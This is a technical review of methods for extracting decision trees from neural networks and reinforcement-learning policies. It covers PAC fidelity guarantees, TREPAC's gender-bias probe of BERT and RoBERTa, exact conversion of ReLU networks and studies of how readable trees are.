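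Other researchers leave out the network and search for a good tree directly. This worked poorly in 2018, when Bastani and colleagues tested an earlier method on cart-pole and it reached a reward of only 104 out of 200 after 200,000 practice runs. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) introduced a much stronger method, SYMPOL, which adjusts a tree's features, thresholds and actions by gradient descent during reinforcement learning. SYMPOL's trees use ordinary single-feature splits and average about 50 nodes. Marton and colleagues argue that VIPER's trees, with around 1,000 nodes, are suitable for systematic verification but not for reading.

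*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* compares SYMPOL with VIPER trees limited to a depth of five or eight. On a version of cart-pole with a maximum reward of 500, SYMPOL earned 500 and the VIPER trees earned 457 and 480. VIPER was slightly ahead on one of two other control tasks and far behind on the other. On five tasks in small grid worlds, the deeper VIPER trees were slightly ahead on two, nearly level on one and clearly behind on two. These results favour learning small trees directly over extracting them from a neural network, but they come from developers of SYMPOL. VIPER's performance also depends on the implementation, since another group reported a cart-pole reward of only 367.

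*Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) likewise reports that a different method clearly outperforms VIPER, especially when trees are small. Some methods search for the best possible tree of a given size, but according to *SPOT* (2025), these exact searches are difficult to scale and need a complete model of a system with a finite number of states. Extraction needs only a trained network and a way to run the system.

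Another approach is to extract a large tree and then prune it according to reward. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) extracted trees with up to 1,024 leaves for ten control tasks. Most trees received about as much reward as their networks, but the half-cheetah tree received 5,023 compared with its network's 8,898, and a tree for a walking robot received 1,815 compared with 3,917. Their pruning method removes the nodes that the policy visits least, runs the smaller tree, and keeps the change only if the reward stays above a limit. The test runs are essential because a rarely visited node may prevent a crash.

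On cart-pole, pruning reduced the tree to six leaves without losing performance. On a harder task, landing a spacecraft with continuous engine control, the average reward fell from 237 with 1,024 leaves to 138 with 116 leaves, then rose to 206 with 32 leaves. Rewards varied so much between episodes that some of these changes may be due to chance. The 32-leaf tree may still be better than the 116-leaf tree, because removing a node changes which states the policy reaches next, and so which of its remaining mistakes affect the reward.

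## Guarantees on fidelity, from query-learning theory to language models

Suppose an extracted tree agrees with its network on 95 of 100 test inputs. Its true fidelity could still be 90%. The usual way to make such results precise is the probably approximately correct (PAC) framework, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Applied to extraction, it fixes a distribution $D$ of inputs and two small numbers, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. A learner meets the standard if its tree $T$ and the network $f$ satisfy

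$$\Pr\!\left[\;\Pr_{x\sim D}\big(T(x)\ne f(x)\big)\le\varepsilon\;\right]\ge 1-\delta .$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, a run has at most a 1% chance of returning a tree with a fidelity below 95%. The convergence theorem of Bastani and colleagues has the same form but compares the tree with the ideal greedy tree instead of the network.

A guarantee of this kind depends on whether a small, faithful tree exists and whether an algorithm can find it in reasonable time. Certifying the fidelity of a finished tree is a separate and much easier problem.

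### Networks that no small tree can match

A network with one hidden layer of 20 units can compute the parity of 20 yes/no features, which is positive when an odd number of them are true. Flipping any one feature changes the class, so if all combinations are equally common, a leaf whose path leaves out a feature receives equal numbers of both classes. An exact tree therefore has to test all 20 features on every path, which takes $2^{20}$ leaves, or over a million. A tree with 1,000 leaves has a fidelity of at most 50.05%, however many queries are used to learn it.

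Boix-Adserà (2024) argues in *Towards a theory of model distillation* that we shouldn't expect an arbitrary network to have a useful simple equivalent, so any guarantee has to assume some structure in what the network has learned. This applies to all trained networks, even though few compute anything like the parity of 20 features.

### Small trees that greedy learners miss

Parity also shows that a small tree can exist and still be hard to find. In the earlier example of parity on two features, neither split has any gain, so C4.5 stops, although a tree with three internal nodes is exact. Suppose the network also has 18 other features that don't affect its output. A learner that keeps splitting, as ExTree does, has to choose features at random until it picks a relevant one, after which the other relevant feature has the largest possible gain. If it picks at random among the features not yet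 used on each path, the finished tree has about 22,000 leaves on average.

Kearns and Mansour identified a condition that rules out such cases in *On the Boosting Ability of Top-Down Decision Tree Learning Algorithms* (1999). They assume that, however the inputs are weighted, some available split predicts the class with an error of at most $\frac12 - \gamma$. The advantage $\gamma$ over guessing can be small, but it has to be there at every node. Greedy splitting then reaches any error $\varepsilon$ with a tree whose size depends on $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ but not on the number of features:

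| Splitting criterion | Sufficient tree size |
|---|---|
| Gini impurity (CART) | $(1/\varepsilon)^{O(1/\gamma^2\varepsilon^2)}$ |
| Entropy (C4.5) | $(1/\varepsilon)^{O(\log(1/\varepsilon)/\gamma^2)}$ |
| $2\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, where $q$ is the share of positives | $(1/\varepsilon)^{O(1/\gamma^2)}$ |

The notation $O(\cdot)$ hides a constant factor, which here is in the exponent. These bounds help explain why greedy learners often work, but they are usually far too large to predict the size of a real tree. Parity violates the condition because predicting it from any single feature gives an error of exactly one half.

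Membership queries allow a different splitting criterion, the influence of a feature, which is the chance that flipping the feature changes the network's prediction. A program can estimate it by querying pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If the network computes the parity of two features among 20, a program can identify both with 21 queries, one for an input and one for each of the 20 versions with a single feature flipped, because the prediction changes only when a relevant feature is flipped. A learner that looks at one feature at a time cannot identify them from any number of random examples.

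*Top-Down Induction of Decision Trees* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2020) analyses trees that always split on the most influential feature. If some tree of size $s$ computes the function exactly, and all inputs are equally likely, this rule builds a tree of size at most $s^{O(\log(s/\varepsilon)\log(1/\varepsilon))}$ with error $\varepsilon$. For some functions, the paper shows that the rule builds a tree of size about $s^{\log s}$, ignoring constants and smaller factors in the exponent. Splitting greedily on influence therefore solves the parity problem but can still produce a tree far larger than necessary.

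### What queries make possible

Other algorithms abandon greedy splitting. In *Learning Decision Trees Using the Fourier Spectrum* (1991), Kushilevitz and Mansour write the function as a weighted sum of parities. If the classes are $+1$ and $-1$, every function of $d$ yes/no features has the form

$$f(x)=\sum_{S}\hat f(S)\,\chi_S(x),\qquad \chi_S(x)=(-1)^{\sum_{i\in S}x_i},$$

where $S$ ranges over all sets of features. For a tree with $L$ leaves, the absolute values of the weights add up to at most $L$. Dropping all weights smaller than $\varepsilon/L$ therefore adds at most $\varepsilon$ to the squared error, and at most $L^2/\varepsilon$ weights remain. With 16 leaves and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, that is at most 5,120 weights, however many features there are. Membership queries let the algorithm find these weights without checking all $2^d$ sets.

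The algorithm runs in polynomial time when all inputs are equally likely. Parity is its easiest case because one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. But the algorithm outputs the sign of a weighted sum of up to thousands of parities, which is even harder to read than a large tree.

Bshouty's *Exact Learning via the Monotone Theory* (1993) removes the restriction on the distribution. His algorithm also uses equivalence queries, in which the learner submits a complete hypothesis and receives either confirmation or an input on which the hypothesis is wrong. A network cannot answer such a query, but Angluin had already shown that the learner can instead compare the hypothesis with the network on random inputs, which gives a PAC guarantee in place of exact learning. Bshouty's algorithm takes polynomial time, but it returns a logical formula with three levels, which again is not a tree.

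Requiring a small tree makes the problem much harder. Suppose some tree of size $s$ computes a function exactly. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023), in *Properly Learning Decision Trees with Queries Is NP-Hard*, prove that finding a tree of size $s$ with small error is NP-hard, even when the learner can make membership queries in addition to receiving random examples from a distribution. This means that a fast algorithm for the task would also solve a large class of problems for which no fast algorithm is known. Researchers had known since the early days of PAC learning that the task is NP-hard with random examples alone. *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024) extends the result for queries to learners that may return a tree larger than the smallest one by any constant factor.

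These results assume the worst case, including the worst distribution of inputs. When all inputs are equally likely, a 2022 algorithm by Blanc, Lange, Qiao and Tan uses queries to find a tree in time that Boix-Adserà gives as roughly $d^2\cdot s^{O(\log\log s)}$, which is close to polynomial because the exponent grows so slowly. The best guarantee for random examples under any distribution is much weaker. The algorithm takes time $d^{O(\log s)}$ and may return a tree of about that size.

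NP-hardness means that no fast method can be guaranteed to find the best tree with 15 internal nodes for every network, but it is no reason to expect a bad tree. If fidelity is disappointing, the search may have missed a better tree of that size, even if the network can be approximated well by one.

### TREPAC: a sample size chosen in advance

In *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2025), Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues tried to attach a PAC guarantee to a practical extraction algorithm, TREPAC. It uses the PAC framework to determine how many queries to make before growing the tree.

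The classical calculation is short. A tree that disagrees with the network on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs matches it on all $m$ random examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-\varepsilon m}$. If the learner chooses from a set $H$ of possible trees, the chance that any bad one matches every example is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Keeping this below $\delta$ requires

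$$m\ge\frac{\ln(|H|/\delta)}{\varepsilon} .$$

Small trees rarely fit a network's answers perfectly, so Ozaki and colleagues allow up to $k$ errors on the sample. The published version of their theorem requires

$$m\ge\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{|H|\,(k+1)}{\delta\,\varepsilon^{k}}+k .$$

TREPAC then works as follows.

1. Draw $m$ inputs and query the oracle for their classes.
2. Start with a single node and put it in a queue.
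3. Take the next node from the queue and give it the single-feature split with the lowest entropy.
4. Put each new leaf in the queue if it misclassifies more than $k/(n+1)$ examples, where $n$ is the maximum number of internal nodes.
5. Stop when the tree makes at most $k$ errors on the sample, reaches its maximum size or has no nodes left in the queue.

The limit in step 4 comes from dividing the permitted errors equally among the $n+1$ leaves of a full-sized tree. TREPAC makes all its queries before the first split, so it does not add samples at its nodes as TREPAN does. Ozaki and colleagues leave sampling within nodes to future work because it changes the distribution that the guarantee refers to.

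### Pronouns in BERT and RoBERTa

The experiments test four language models from 2018 and 2019 for gender bias, the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa. These models fill in a missing word in a sentence. Each test sentence has a blank, then a birth period, a place and an occupation, as in "___ was born after 1970 in Africa and is a singer". The oracle reports whether the model ranks "he" or "she" higher for the blank. There are five birth periods, nine places and eight occupations, so 22 yes/no features describe $5\times 9\times 8 = 360$ possible sentences.

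Ozaki and colleagues set $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.1$, which means a fidelity of at least 80% with 90% confidence. They took the number of possible trees with $n$ internal nodes to be $n^{22}$. For three internal nodes and no errors, the required sample is

$$\frac{\ln(3^{22}/0.1)}{0.2}=\frac{24.17+2.30}{0.2}\approx 132 .$$

The extracted trees split mainly on occupation. The rule that a nurse is female accounted for half of the rules counted, and rules that industrialists, footballers and boxers are male made up another 46%. These results agree with an earlier study that extracted if-then rules from the same models. The trees also make it easy to see which occupations matter most.

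The trees were also faithful. With ten internal nodes and 367 queries, they disagreed with the models on 1.0% to 4.5% of all 360 sentences, averaged over ten runs. But the PAC bound contributed little to this result.

### How much the bound guarantees

The table below lists the published sample sizes and those the classical formula gives for zero errors when $|H|$ is a direct count of trees. A tree with $n$ yes/no tests can have any of $\frac{1}{n+1}\binom{2n}{n}$ shapes, with 22 choices of feature at each internal node and two choices of class at each leaf.

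| Internal nodes | No errors | Up to 5 errors | Up to 10 errors | Up to 15 errors | No errors, trees counted directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 132 | 187 | 235 | 282 | 80 |
| 6 | 209 | 263 | 311 | 358 | 153 |
| 10 | 265 | 319 | 367 | 414 | 253 |
| 18 | 329 | 384 | 432 | 479 | 455 |

Five of the sixteen published sample sizes are larger than 360, the number of possible sentences. Querying every sentence once would take fewer queries and would give the exact fidelity of any tree. A random sample of 367 sentences, drawn with replacement, covers only about 230 different ones.

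The formula $n^{22}$ gives the wrong number of trees. For three internal nodes, it gives 31 billion, but there are only about 850,000, so the sample is larger than necessary. For 18 nodes, it gives about $4\times10^{27}$, but the direct count is about $4\times10^{38}$. Many of those trees make identical predictions, so fewer than 455 samples may be enough, but the published count does not justify 329.

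The proof for $k > 0$ also has a gap. It adds up the probabilities that a bad tree makes 0 to $k$ errors, but omits the number of ways the errors can fall among the $m$ examples. It then replaces every term with the last one, although without those counts the term for zero errors is the largest. The final formula has $\varepsilon^k$ in the denominator, where the proof's last inequality would put it in the numerator. This raises the sample size, which partly compensates for the gap. For three nodes and five errors, an exact calculation with the published number of trees still supports a sample of 187. For 18 nodes and 15 errors, the same calculation bounds the chance of failure at 1.65 instead of 0.1, which guarantees nothing because a probability is never above 1. The sample sizes for zero errors are unaffected because the formula is the classical one in that case.

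Ozaki and colleagues also assume that the language model is equivalent to a tree in the set. The classical calculation holds without this assumption for any network, as long as the learner finds a tree with few enough errors on the sample. The assumption ensures that such a tree exists, but a greedy learner may still miss it, as it does with parity. In the experiments, trees needed 18 internal nodes to match every sampled answer and 10 to make at most five errors. The three-node trees therefore did not meet the condition for the sample of 132, and the guarantee did not apply to them.

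Another way to obtain the guarantee is to choose the tree size using Kearns and Mansour's theorem, but Ozaki and colleagues' settings make the guarantee nearly trivial. They set the advantage $\gamma$ to $0.5-\varepsilon = 0.3$, which assumes that a single split already has an error of at most 20%, the target for the whole tree. They got their four tree sizes by trying four values for the theorem's unspecified constant.

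Even a valid guarantee of 80% would be weak for an audit of bias. Each occupation appears in 45 of the 360 sentences (12.5%), so a tree could be wrong about every sentence that mentions a nurse and still meet the target.

Ozaki and colleagues suggest that the RoBERTa models may be more complex than the BERT models, because their trees had more errors on the samples. But at ten nodes and 367 queries, the RoBERTa trees did not always have more errors. The trees for BERT-base misclassified 1.9% of the sample, compared with 1.4% for RoBERTa-large. On all 360 sentences, the error rates for the two base models were almost equal, at 4.5% and 4.4%.

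### Certifying a finished tree with fresh queries

The sample in TREPAC has to be large because the learner picks the tree after seeing the network's answers. With billions of trees to choose from, an inaccurate one might match the sample by luck. If the program draws new inputs and queries the network on them after the tree is fixed, only that tree needs checking, so $|H|$ is 1.

Eleven fresh queries are enough to certify TREPAC's own target of 80% fidelity at 90% confidence if the tree agrees with the network on all of them, because $0.8^{11}$ is below 0.1. A tree that sometimes disagrees with the network needs a few more. Fifty fresh queries with at most five disagreements would also be enough.

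Hoeffding's inequality gives a general rule. If $F$ is the true fidelity and $\hat F$ is the share of agreement on $n$ independent fresh inputs, then

$$\Pr\big(|\hat F-F|\ge t\big)\le 2e^{-2nt^2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad n=\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2}$$

queries put the estimate within $t$ of the truth with probability at least $1-\delta$. For two percentage points at 95% confidence, $n$ is $3.69/0.0008$, or about 4,600. The number does not depend on the size of the tree, the number of features, the kind of network or the algorithm that produced the tree. The rule also allows for the worst case, a fidelity near 50%. At a fidelity of about 95%, an ordinary confidence interval reaches the same precision with roughly 460 queries.

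| Margin at 95% confidence | Fresh queries by Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 738 |
| 2 points | 4,612 |
| 1 point | 18,445 |
| 0.1 points | 1,844,440 |

TREPAN's rule for closing a pure node applies similar reasoning to one leaf at a time. Checking the whole tree is simpler and gives the figure readers usually want.

The inputs must be new, because the estimate tends to be too high if the same sample was also used to choose thresholds, prune the tree or select the best of several trees. Someone who compares 100 candidate trees on one sample can correct for this by replacing $2/\delta$ with $200/\delta$, which raises the number of queries for a margin of two percentage points from about 4,600 to about 10,400.

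The certificate also holds only for the distribution that supplied the inputs. In the lending example, the tree matched the network on 95% of generated applicants but only 90% of real ones, so a test on generated applicants would have certified 95% however many were used. Measuring fidelity on real inputs avoids this problem and requires no true labels. A hospital with 4,600 undiagnosed patient records could therefore measure fidelity on its own patients to within two percentage points. With only 300 records, Hoeffding's margin is almost eight points.

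A sample of 4,600 random queries will most likely include nobody from a group that makes up one patient in 10,000, so certifying the tree's fidelity on that group requires sampling the group separately and reporting the result separately.

### Reading the network's representations as well as its answers

A membership query returns only the network's output for a chosen input. Boix-Adserà studies what a learner gains by also examining the network's internals. He defines PAC-distillation, in which the learner receives the source model, including its weights, and random unlabelled inputs. With high probability, it must return a simpler model that disagrees with the source on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. A learner can ignore the weights and use the model only to label examples, so distillation is never harder than learning from those labels.

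His result for trees relies on the linear representation property. Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of the network's internal activations for input $x$. The network represents a feature $g$ linearly if some list of weights $w_g$, with a length of at most $\tau$, satisfies

$$w_g^{\top}\phi(x)=g(x)\quad\text{for every input } x .$$

Boix-Adserà assumes that the network computes a tree of size $s$ exactly and represents every partial path of that tree in this way. For example, if a path starts with "$a$ is true, $b$ is false", both "$a$" and "$a$ and not-$b$" must be readable from the activations.

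The algorithm searches for these paths by starting with short ones and extending them one condition at a time. It extends a path only if a linear formula with small weights can detect it from the activations, so it doesn't have to try all of the roughly 500,000 combinations of five conditions that 20 yes/no features allow. The algorithm then joins the paths that pass this test into the tree that best matches the network. Under the assumption, a relevant feature in a parity function passes the test even though it has no correlation with the output, so the search can continue where no single split gives a greedy learner any gain.

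If all inputs are equally likely, the running time is polynomial in the number of features, the size of the tree and the size of the representation. Boix-Adserà describes this as the first polynomial-time algorithm for distilling networks into trees. For an arbitrary distribution of inputs, the time also grows with $2^r$, where $r$ is the depth of the tree. The value of $2^r$ is about 1,000 at depth ten and over 260,000 at depth 18, the depth of the power-grid tree in the previous section.

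Experiments have recovered trees from deep networks trained on functions that were decision trees. These experiments show that the property can occur, but not how often it holds for networks trained on medical records or images, where no exact tree may exist.

Boix-Adserà also proves that when models in the source class have arbitrarily close matches in the target class, a number of samples proportional to $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ is enough, however many models the classes contain. Certifying a single finished tree requires samples at the same rate. The theorem does not provide a fast algorithm. When no close match exists and the aim is only to find the best available model, some classes need far more samples, and for some no finite number is enough.

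Le and Weber (2026), in *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization*, apply the approach to computations that repeat a small rule across a network of connected points. In every round, each point updates its one bit from its neighbours' bits. A small tree can represent the rule even when no small tree can represent the whole computation. An example is checking whether a path of at most two steps connects two given points. With 20 possible intermediate points, a tree for this computation needs at least $2^{20}$ leaves, because it has to record which of the two connections is missing for each intermediate point.

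Le and Weber therefore distil the source network into a graph neural network, whose structure already contains the repetition, and extract only the rule as a tree. Their guarantee again requires the source network to represent partial paths linearly, this time after the repeated updates. The running time includes a factor of $2^{nrl}$ for $n$ points, rules of depth $r$ and $l$ rounds. They state that the method is efficient only when the numbers of points and rounds are fixed and the rules are shallow.

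With six points, six rounds and rules of depth two, that factor is already $2^{72}$, so the experiments used a faster approximation without the guarantee. The results were uneven:

| Depth of the rules | Source network's accuracy | Distilled model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 74–76% |
| 3 | 100% | 90–91% |
| 4 | 88% | 63–68% |
| 5 | 79% | 66–69% |

Testing more candidate paths did not reliably improve accuracy. At depth two, the distilled model reached only 76% even after the program tested every candidate. Le and Weber also checked the linear representation property directly by fitting formulas to the activations, with and without a tight limit on the weights. With the limit, the average squared error was above 1 for rules of depth two and three. Setting all the weights to zero would have given a smaller error, so the fitting procedure probably failed. We therefore cannot tell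 from these figures whether the networks had the property the guarantee requires.

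## Size, readability and the case against extracted trees, 2003 to 2026

Enough fresh queries can establish that a tree agrees with its network on 95% of inputs, but that tree may have ten nodes or ten thousand. A tree with ten thousand nodes is of little use to a reader.

### What a larger tree adds

On a single problem, fidelity tends to rise quickly with the first splits and slowly after that. In *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), trees imitated a cart-pole network with 38,531 parameters. Their error relative to the network generally fell until depth eight, which allows up to 255 internal nodes. More than doubling the size of the 2026 drone trees barely raised their fidelity, so they were already past the quick early gains.

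Adding nodes to a tree helps only if there are enough examples to choose the tests at those nodes. Bastani and colleagues found that their trees had higher fidelity than CART's and Breiman and Shang's at every size they compared. They explain that Breiman and Shang's method discards generated inputs that do not reach a node, so it adds few new examples deep in the tree.

Tree size is a poor guide to fidelity across different problems. In *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020) trained networks with two hidden layers of five units on 20 problems, then used C5 to learn trees that test one feature at each split from the networks' outputs. The table gives averages for nine of the problems.

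| Problem | Leaves | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Room occupancy | 2.5 | 99.95% |
| Wine origin | 4.5 | 94.5% |
| Dermatology | 8.1 | 99.4% |
| Balance-scale | 19.0 | 84.6% |
| Artificial problem with a circular boundary | 38.7 | 97.5% |
| Skin-coloured pixels | 48.3 | 91.9% |
| Satellite images | 70.8 | 96.8% |
| Particle collisions | 86.4 | 84.9% |
| Driving simulated sheep | 1,098 | 92.7% |

C5 keeps splitting as long as the examples support it, so a large tree often indicates that the network is hard to imitate. The room occupancy classes are nearly separable by a straight line, so two or three leaves are enough. The paper's text gives lower fidelities than its table for skin pixels (about 86%) and Balance-scale (below 80%), so the fidelities for those two datasets are uncertain.

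Bologna and Hayashi (2018), in *A Comparison Study on Rule Extraction from Neural Network Ensembles*, found a similar pattern with rules. Across 25 problems, the simplest rule sets usually had the highest fidelity. These came from ensembles of single-split trees, which are easy to reproduce.

Image networks are at the other extreme. *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* (2021) reports an attempt to imitate VGG16, a large image classifier, with CART. Even after cost-complexity pruning, the tree had 1,381 nodes, a depth of 54 and a test error of 21.2%. The difficulty arose even though the tree split on features that VGG16 had already computed from the images, rather than on single pixels, which mean little by themselves.

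### The smallest tree for a slanted boundary

Part of the trouble is geometric, and no learning algorithm can remove it. Take again the network that predicts "positive" when two features between 0 and 1 add up to more than 1. A tree with $L$ leaves has $L-1$ splits, and each split is a horizontal or vertical segment that crosses the diagonal boundary at most once. The splits therefore cut the diagonal into at most $L$ pieces, each inside one leaf. If piece $i$ has width $\ell_i$, its leaf contains a square of that width which the diagonal cuts in half. Whichever class the leaf predicts, it is wrong about one of the halves. The widths add up to 1, so with evenly spread inputs the total disagreement is at least

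$$\sum_i \frac{\ell_i^2}{2} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2L} .$$

The even staircase described earlier reaches this limit, so no other tree with single-feature splits can do better with the same number of leaves. Nguyen and colleagues point out that perfect agreement would take infinitely many leaves.

The number of leaves grows much faster when there are more features. A tree can divide each of the first $p-1$ features into $k$ intervals and split every resulting column once on the last feature. This takes $2k^{p-1}$ leaves, and the disagreement shrinks in proportion to $1/k$. For a flat boundary that depends on all $p$ features, no arrangement of single-feature splits improves on that rate. Halving the disagreement therefore takes twice as many leaves with two features, four times as many with three, and 512 times as many with ten.

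Real inputs are rarely spread evenly, and a tree need not follow the parts of the boundary that few inputs come near. The drone trees still roughly fit the formula, though two data points are weak evidence. Their disagreement fell from 2.1% to 1.7% as their size grew 2.3 times, which is the rate expected for a boundary that depends on about five features.

### Converting a network exactly

A tree with oblique splits, which test weighted sums of features, can match many networks exactly. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) gives a general construction, which is easiest to follow for networks of ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise, so once we know which units have positive sums, the whole network reduces to a linear formula in the original inputs.

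The tree tests the hidden units one by one, starting with the first layer. Each test checks whether a weighted sum of the original features is positive. The weights for later layers depend on which earlier units are on, so they differ between branches. After the last hidden unit, each leaf holds the linear formula that the network applies to the inputs that arrive there. If layer $i$ has $m_i$ units, the depth and the number of leaves are

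$$d = \sum_i m_i, \qquad \text{leaves} = 2^d .$$

Sixty-four hidden units give about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ leaves. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has an equivalent tree of this kind. For units with smoothly curved outputs, such as sigmoids, Aytekin's tree needs infinitely many branches at each node.

Many of the leaves cannot be reached because the conditions on their paths contradict each other. For a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units and $n$ inputs, a standard result in geometry limits the number of reachable leaves to $\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{m}{i}$. With 64 units, the limit is 2,081 for two inputs and about 17 trillion for 13, the number of features in Craven's heart-disease data.

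A very small network can yield a quite readable tree. Aytekin trained a network with four hidden units to compute $y = x^2$ for $x$ between −2.5 and 2.5. Removing contradictory and redundant tests reduced its tree from 16 leaves to five, each with a straight-line formula. Above $x = 1$, for example, the network computes $3.47x - 2.83$, so at $x = 10$ it would return about 32 instead of 100. A tree learned from queries between −2.5 and 2.5 could not reveal this error, because none of its examples come from outside that range.

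*Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) shows that a network with $M$ units can represent a tree with $2^M$ leaves and weighted-sum tests. The network is compact because all the branches share the same weights, and writing it out as a tree loses that compactness.

Nguyen and colleagues measured how large exact trees are in practice. Ten hidden units allow 1,024 on/off patterns, but after removing contradictory rules and pruning, the trees for their 20 problems averaged between 10 and 282 rules. The trees agreed with the networks on all test inputs. For driving sheep, the exact tree had 282 rules while the C5 tree had 1,098 leaves. For the circular boundary, the exact tree had 13 rules and the C5 tree had 39 leaves.

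The exact tree's individual rules are much longer, however. One C5 rule classifies a pixel as skin if its blue value is above 92, its green value at most 157 and its red value above 231. The corresponding rule from the exact tree has 11 inequalities, each with three colour weights and a threshold, for a total of 44 numbers. Nguyen and colleagues suggest drawing the regions on a colour map instead, which works well with three features but not with thirty.

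Extended C-Net is a compromise that uses C5 only for the last step, from the final hidden layer to the class, and then translates C5's tests back into the original features. On Balance-scale, its nine rules reached 97.5% fidelity, against 84.6% for C5's tree with 19 leaves, but each rule had about seven conditions on weighted sums.

A sampled tree is not guaranteed to match the network on inputs the learner never queried, and it does not show how the network weighs its features against each other. But the user can control the tree's size, and each test involves only one familiar quantity. Building the tree also requires only the network's outputs, while exact conversion requires its weights.

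### Training networks that suit small trees

Someone who controls the training can make a network easier to imitate. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) adds penalties during training that push many weights towards zero and the remaining weight vectors towards right angles to each other. For each data set, it selects the extracted tree with the shortest average path among those that predict as well as an ordinary network. These trees had shorter paths than trees extracted from ordinary networks, but their fidelity was higher in most cases. All but one of their fidelity scores were at least 0.90.

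Bologna and Hayashi change the architecture so that each unit in the first hidden layer receives only one feature and passes it through a staircase function. The predicted class can then change only at known values of single features, so their program extracts rules with ordinary thresholds that match the network on every training example. A new input may match no rule, and the network then classifies it without an explanation.

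How well the network was trained may matter too. In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (2019), decision trees imitated well-trained text classifiers more closely than poorly trained ones. On 100,000 Amazon reviews, the tree for the better of two networks had an average F1 score of 0.85.

### Optimal trees instead of greedy ones

CART may also miss a better tree of the same size. Programs that search for the best tree can use a network's labels as easily as true ones. *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (2025) argues that exact algorithms have made trees more useful as surrogates. Finding the best tree is NP-hard, but Vidal and Ferry cite estimates that general-purpose optimisation programs have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s.

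How much an optimal search helps depends on why the greedy tree falls short. For parity on two features, an optimal search finds the exact tree that C4.5 misses. It gains little on the diagonal boundary. CART, limited to four leaves and given unlimited examples, splits the first feature at 0.5 and then splits each half on the second feature. The resulting tree has a disagreement of about 13.4%, compared with a minimum of 12.5% for four leaves.

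Tests on ordinary data suggest that optimal trees are usually only slightly more accurate than CART's. *Optimal Classification Trees* (2017), by Dimitris Bertsimas and Jack Dunn, compared the two on 53 data sets and found an average improvement in accuracy of one to two percentage points. Allowing weighted sums in the splits raised the improvement to three to five points. Those trees learned from true labels, and comparable measurements on a network's labels are scarce, so it is uncertain how much optimal trees would narrow the gap between an extracted tree and its network. They would probably help most with very small trees, where one poor split at the root does a lot of harm.

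### Features matter more than search

A better feature can let single-feature splits match a boundary that they would otherwise have to approximate. Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub (2026), in *On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification*, tested this with polynomials, where the correct rule is known. A quadratic $ax^2+bx+c$ has real roots when $b^2 \ge 4ac$. Given the ratio $b^2/ac$ as a feature, CART found a threshold near 4.0 and classified every case correctly. It must also have used a threshold near zero, because the roots are always real when $a$ and $c$ have opposite signs. For cubics, a similar ratio gave a threshold of 3.999, close to the exact value of 4.

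Quintics, polynomials of degree five, were the hard case. They can have one, three or five real roots. Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub generated 40,000 of them with coefficients between −10 and 10. The scores below are balanced accuracies, which give each class equal weight, so guessing scores 33%.

| Features | Network | Directly learned tree | Extracted tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients only | 84.3% | 59.9% | – |
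| Coefficients and sign changes at critical points | 89.9% | 84.2% | – |
| All 63 engineered features | 87.0% | 68.2% | 84.6% |

Crit8, the feature added in the second row, counts the sign changes in the polynomial's values at its peaks and troughs, taken in order. Adding it raised the tree's score by 24 points and the network's by less than six.

CART built the extracted tree from the training polynomials, relabelled by the network, without generated queries. The tree's predictions matched the network's on 98.9% of test cases and closed 87% of the gap. Crit8 accounted for 97.5% of the tree's feature importance. The network's labels therefore helped CART find the useful feature among 63, but someone who already knew which feature to use could get almost the same accuracy without a network. Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub did not report a tree extracted from the network that saw only the coefficients,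 which would have been the more demanding test.

Their tree for quintics also contains an error that a mathematician could spot by reading it. It predicts five real roots whenever Crit8, the number of sign changes in the sequence of critical values, is two or more. With exactly two sign changes, the first and last critical values have the same sign, so the curve crosses the axis twice between the first and last critical points and once outside them, giving three real roots.

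The reported score of 62.1% with engineered features also looks wrong. Those features included sign counts from Sturm's theorem, and the counts at minus and plus infinity differ by exactly the number of distinct real roots, so a small tree using them should be nearly perfect. The program may have calculated the counts incorrectly, so the quintic results are weak evidence about what trees can do with good features.

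The comparison on simpler polynomials is more convincing. When the coefficients of degree-four polynomials were up to ten times larger than in training, the accuracy of a network that used raw coefficients fell from 95.4% to 83.1%, while trees that used exact algebraic quantities stayed at 100%.

### Tests with readers

Most studies of extraction report node counts but don't test whether people understand the trees. Johan Huysmans and colleagues tested this in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models* (2011). They asked 51 graduate business students to solve problems using decision tables, binary trees, ordinary rules and rules with weighted sums. The students were most accurate, fastest and most confident with the tables, and preferred them. Larger models led to more mistakes, slower answers and less confidence.

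A decision table lists combinations of conditions, in rows or columns, with the class for each. It can carry the same information as a tree, so presenting a small extracted tree as a table might help readers without changing its fidelity.

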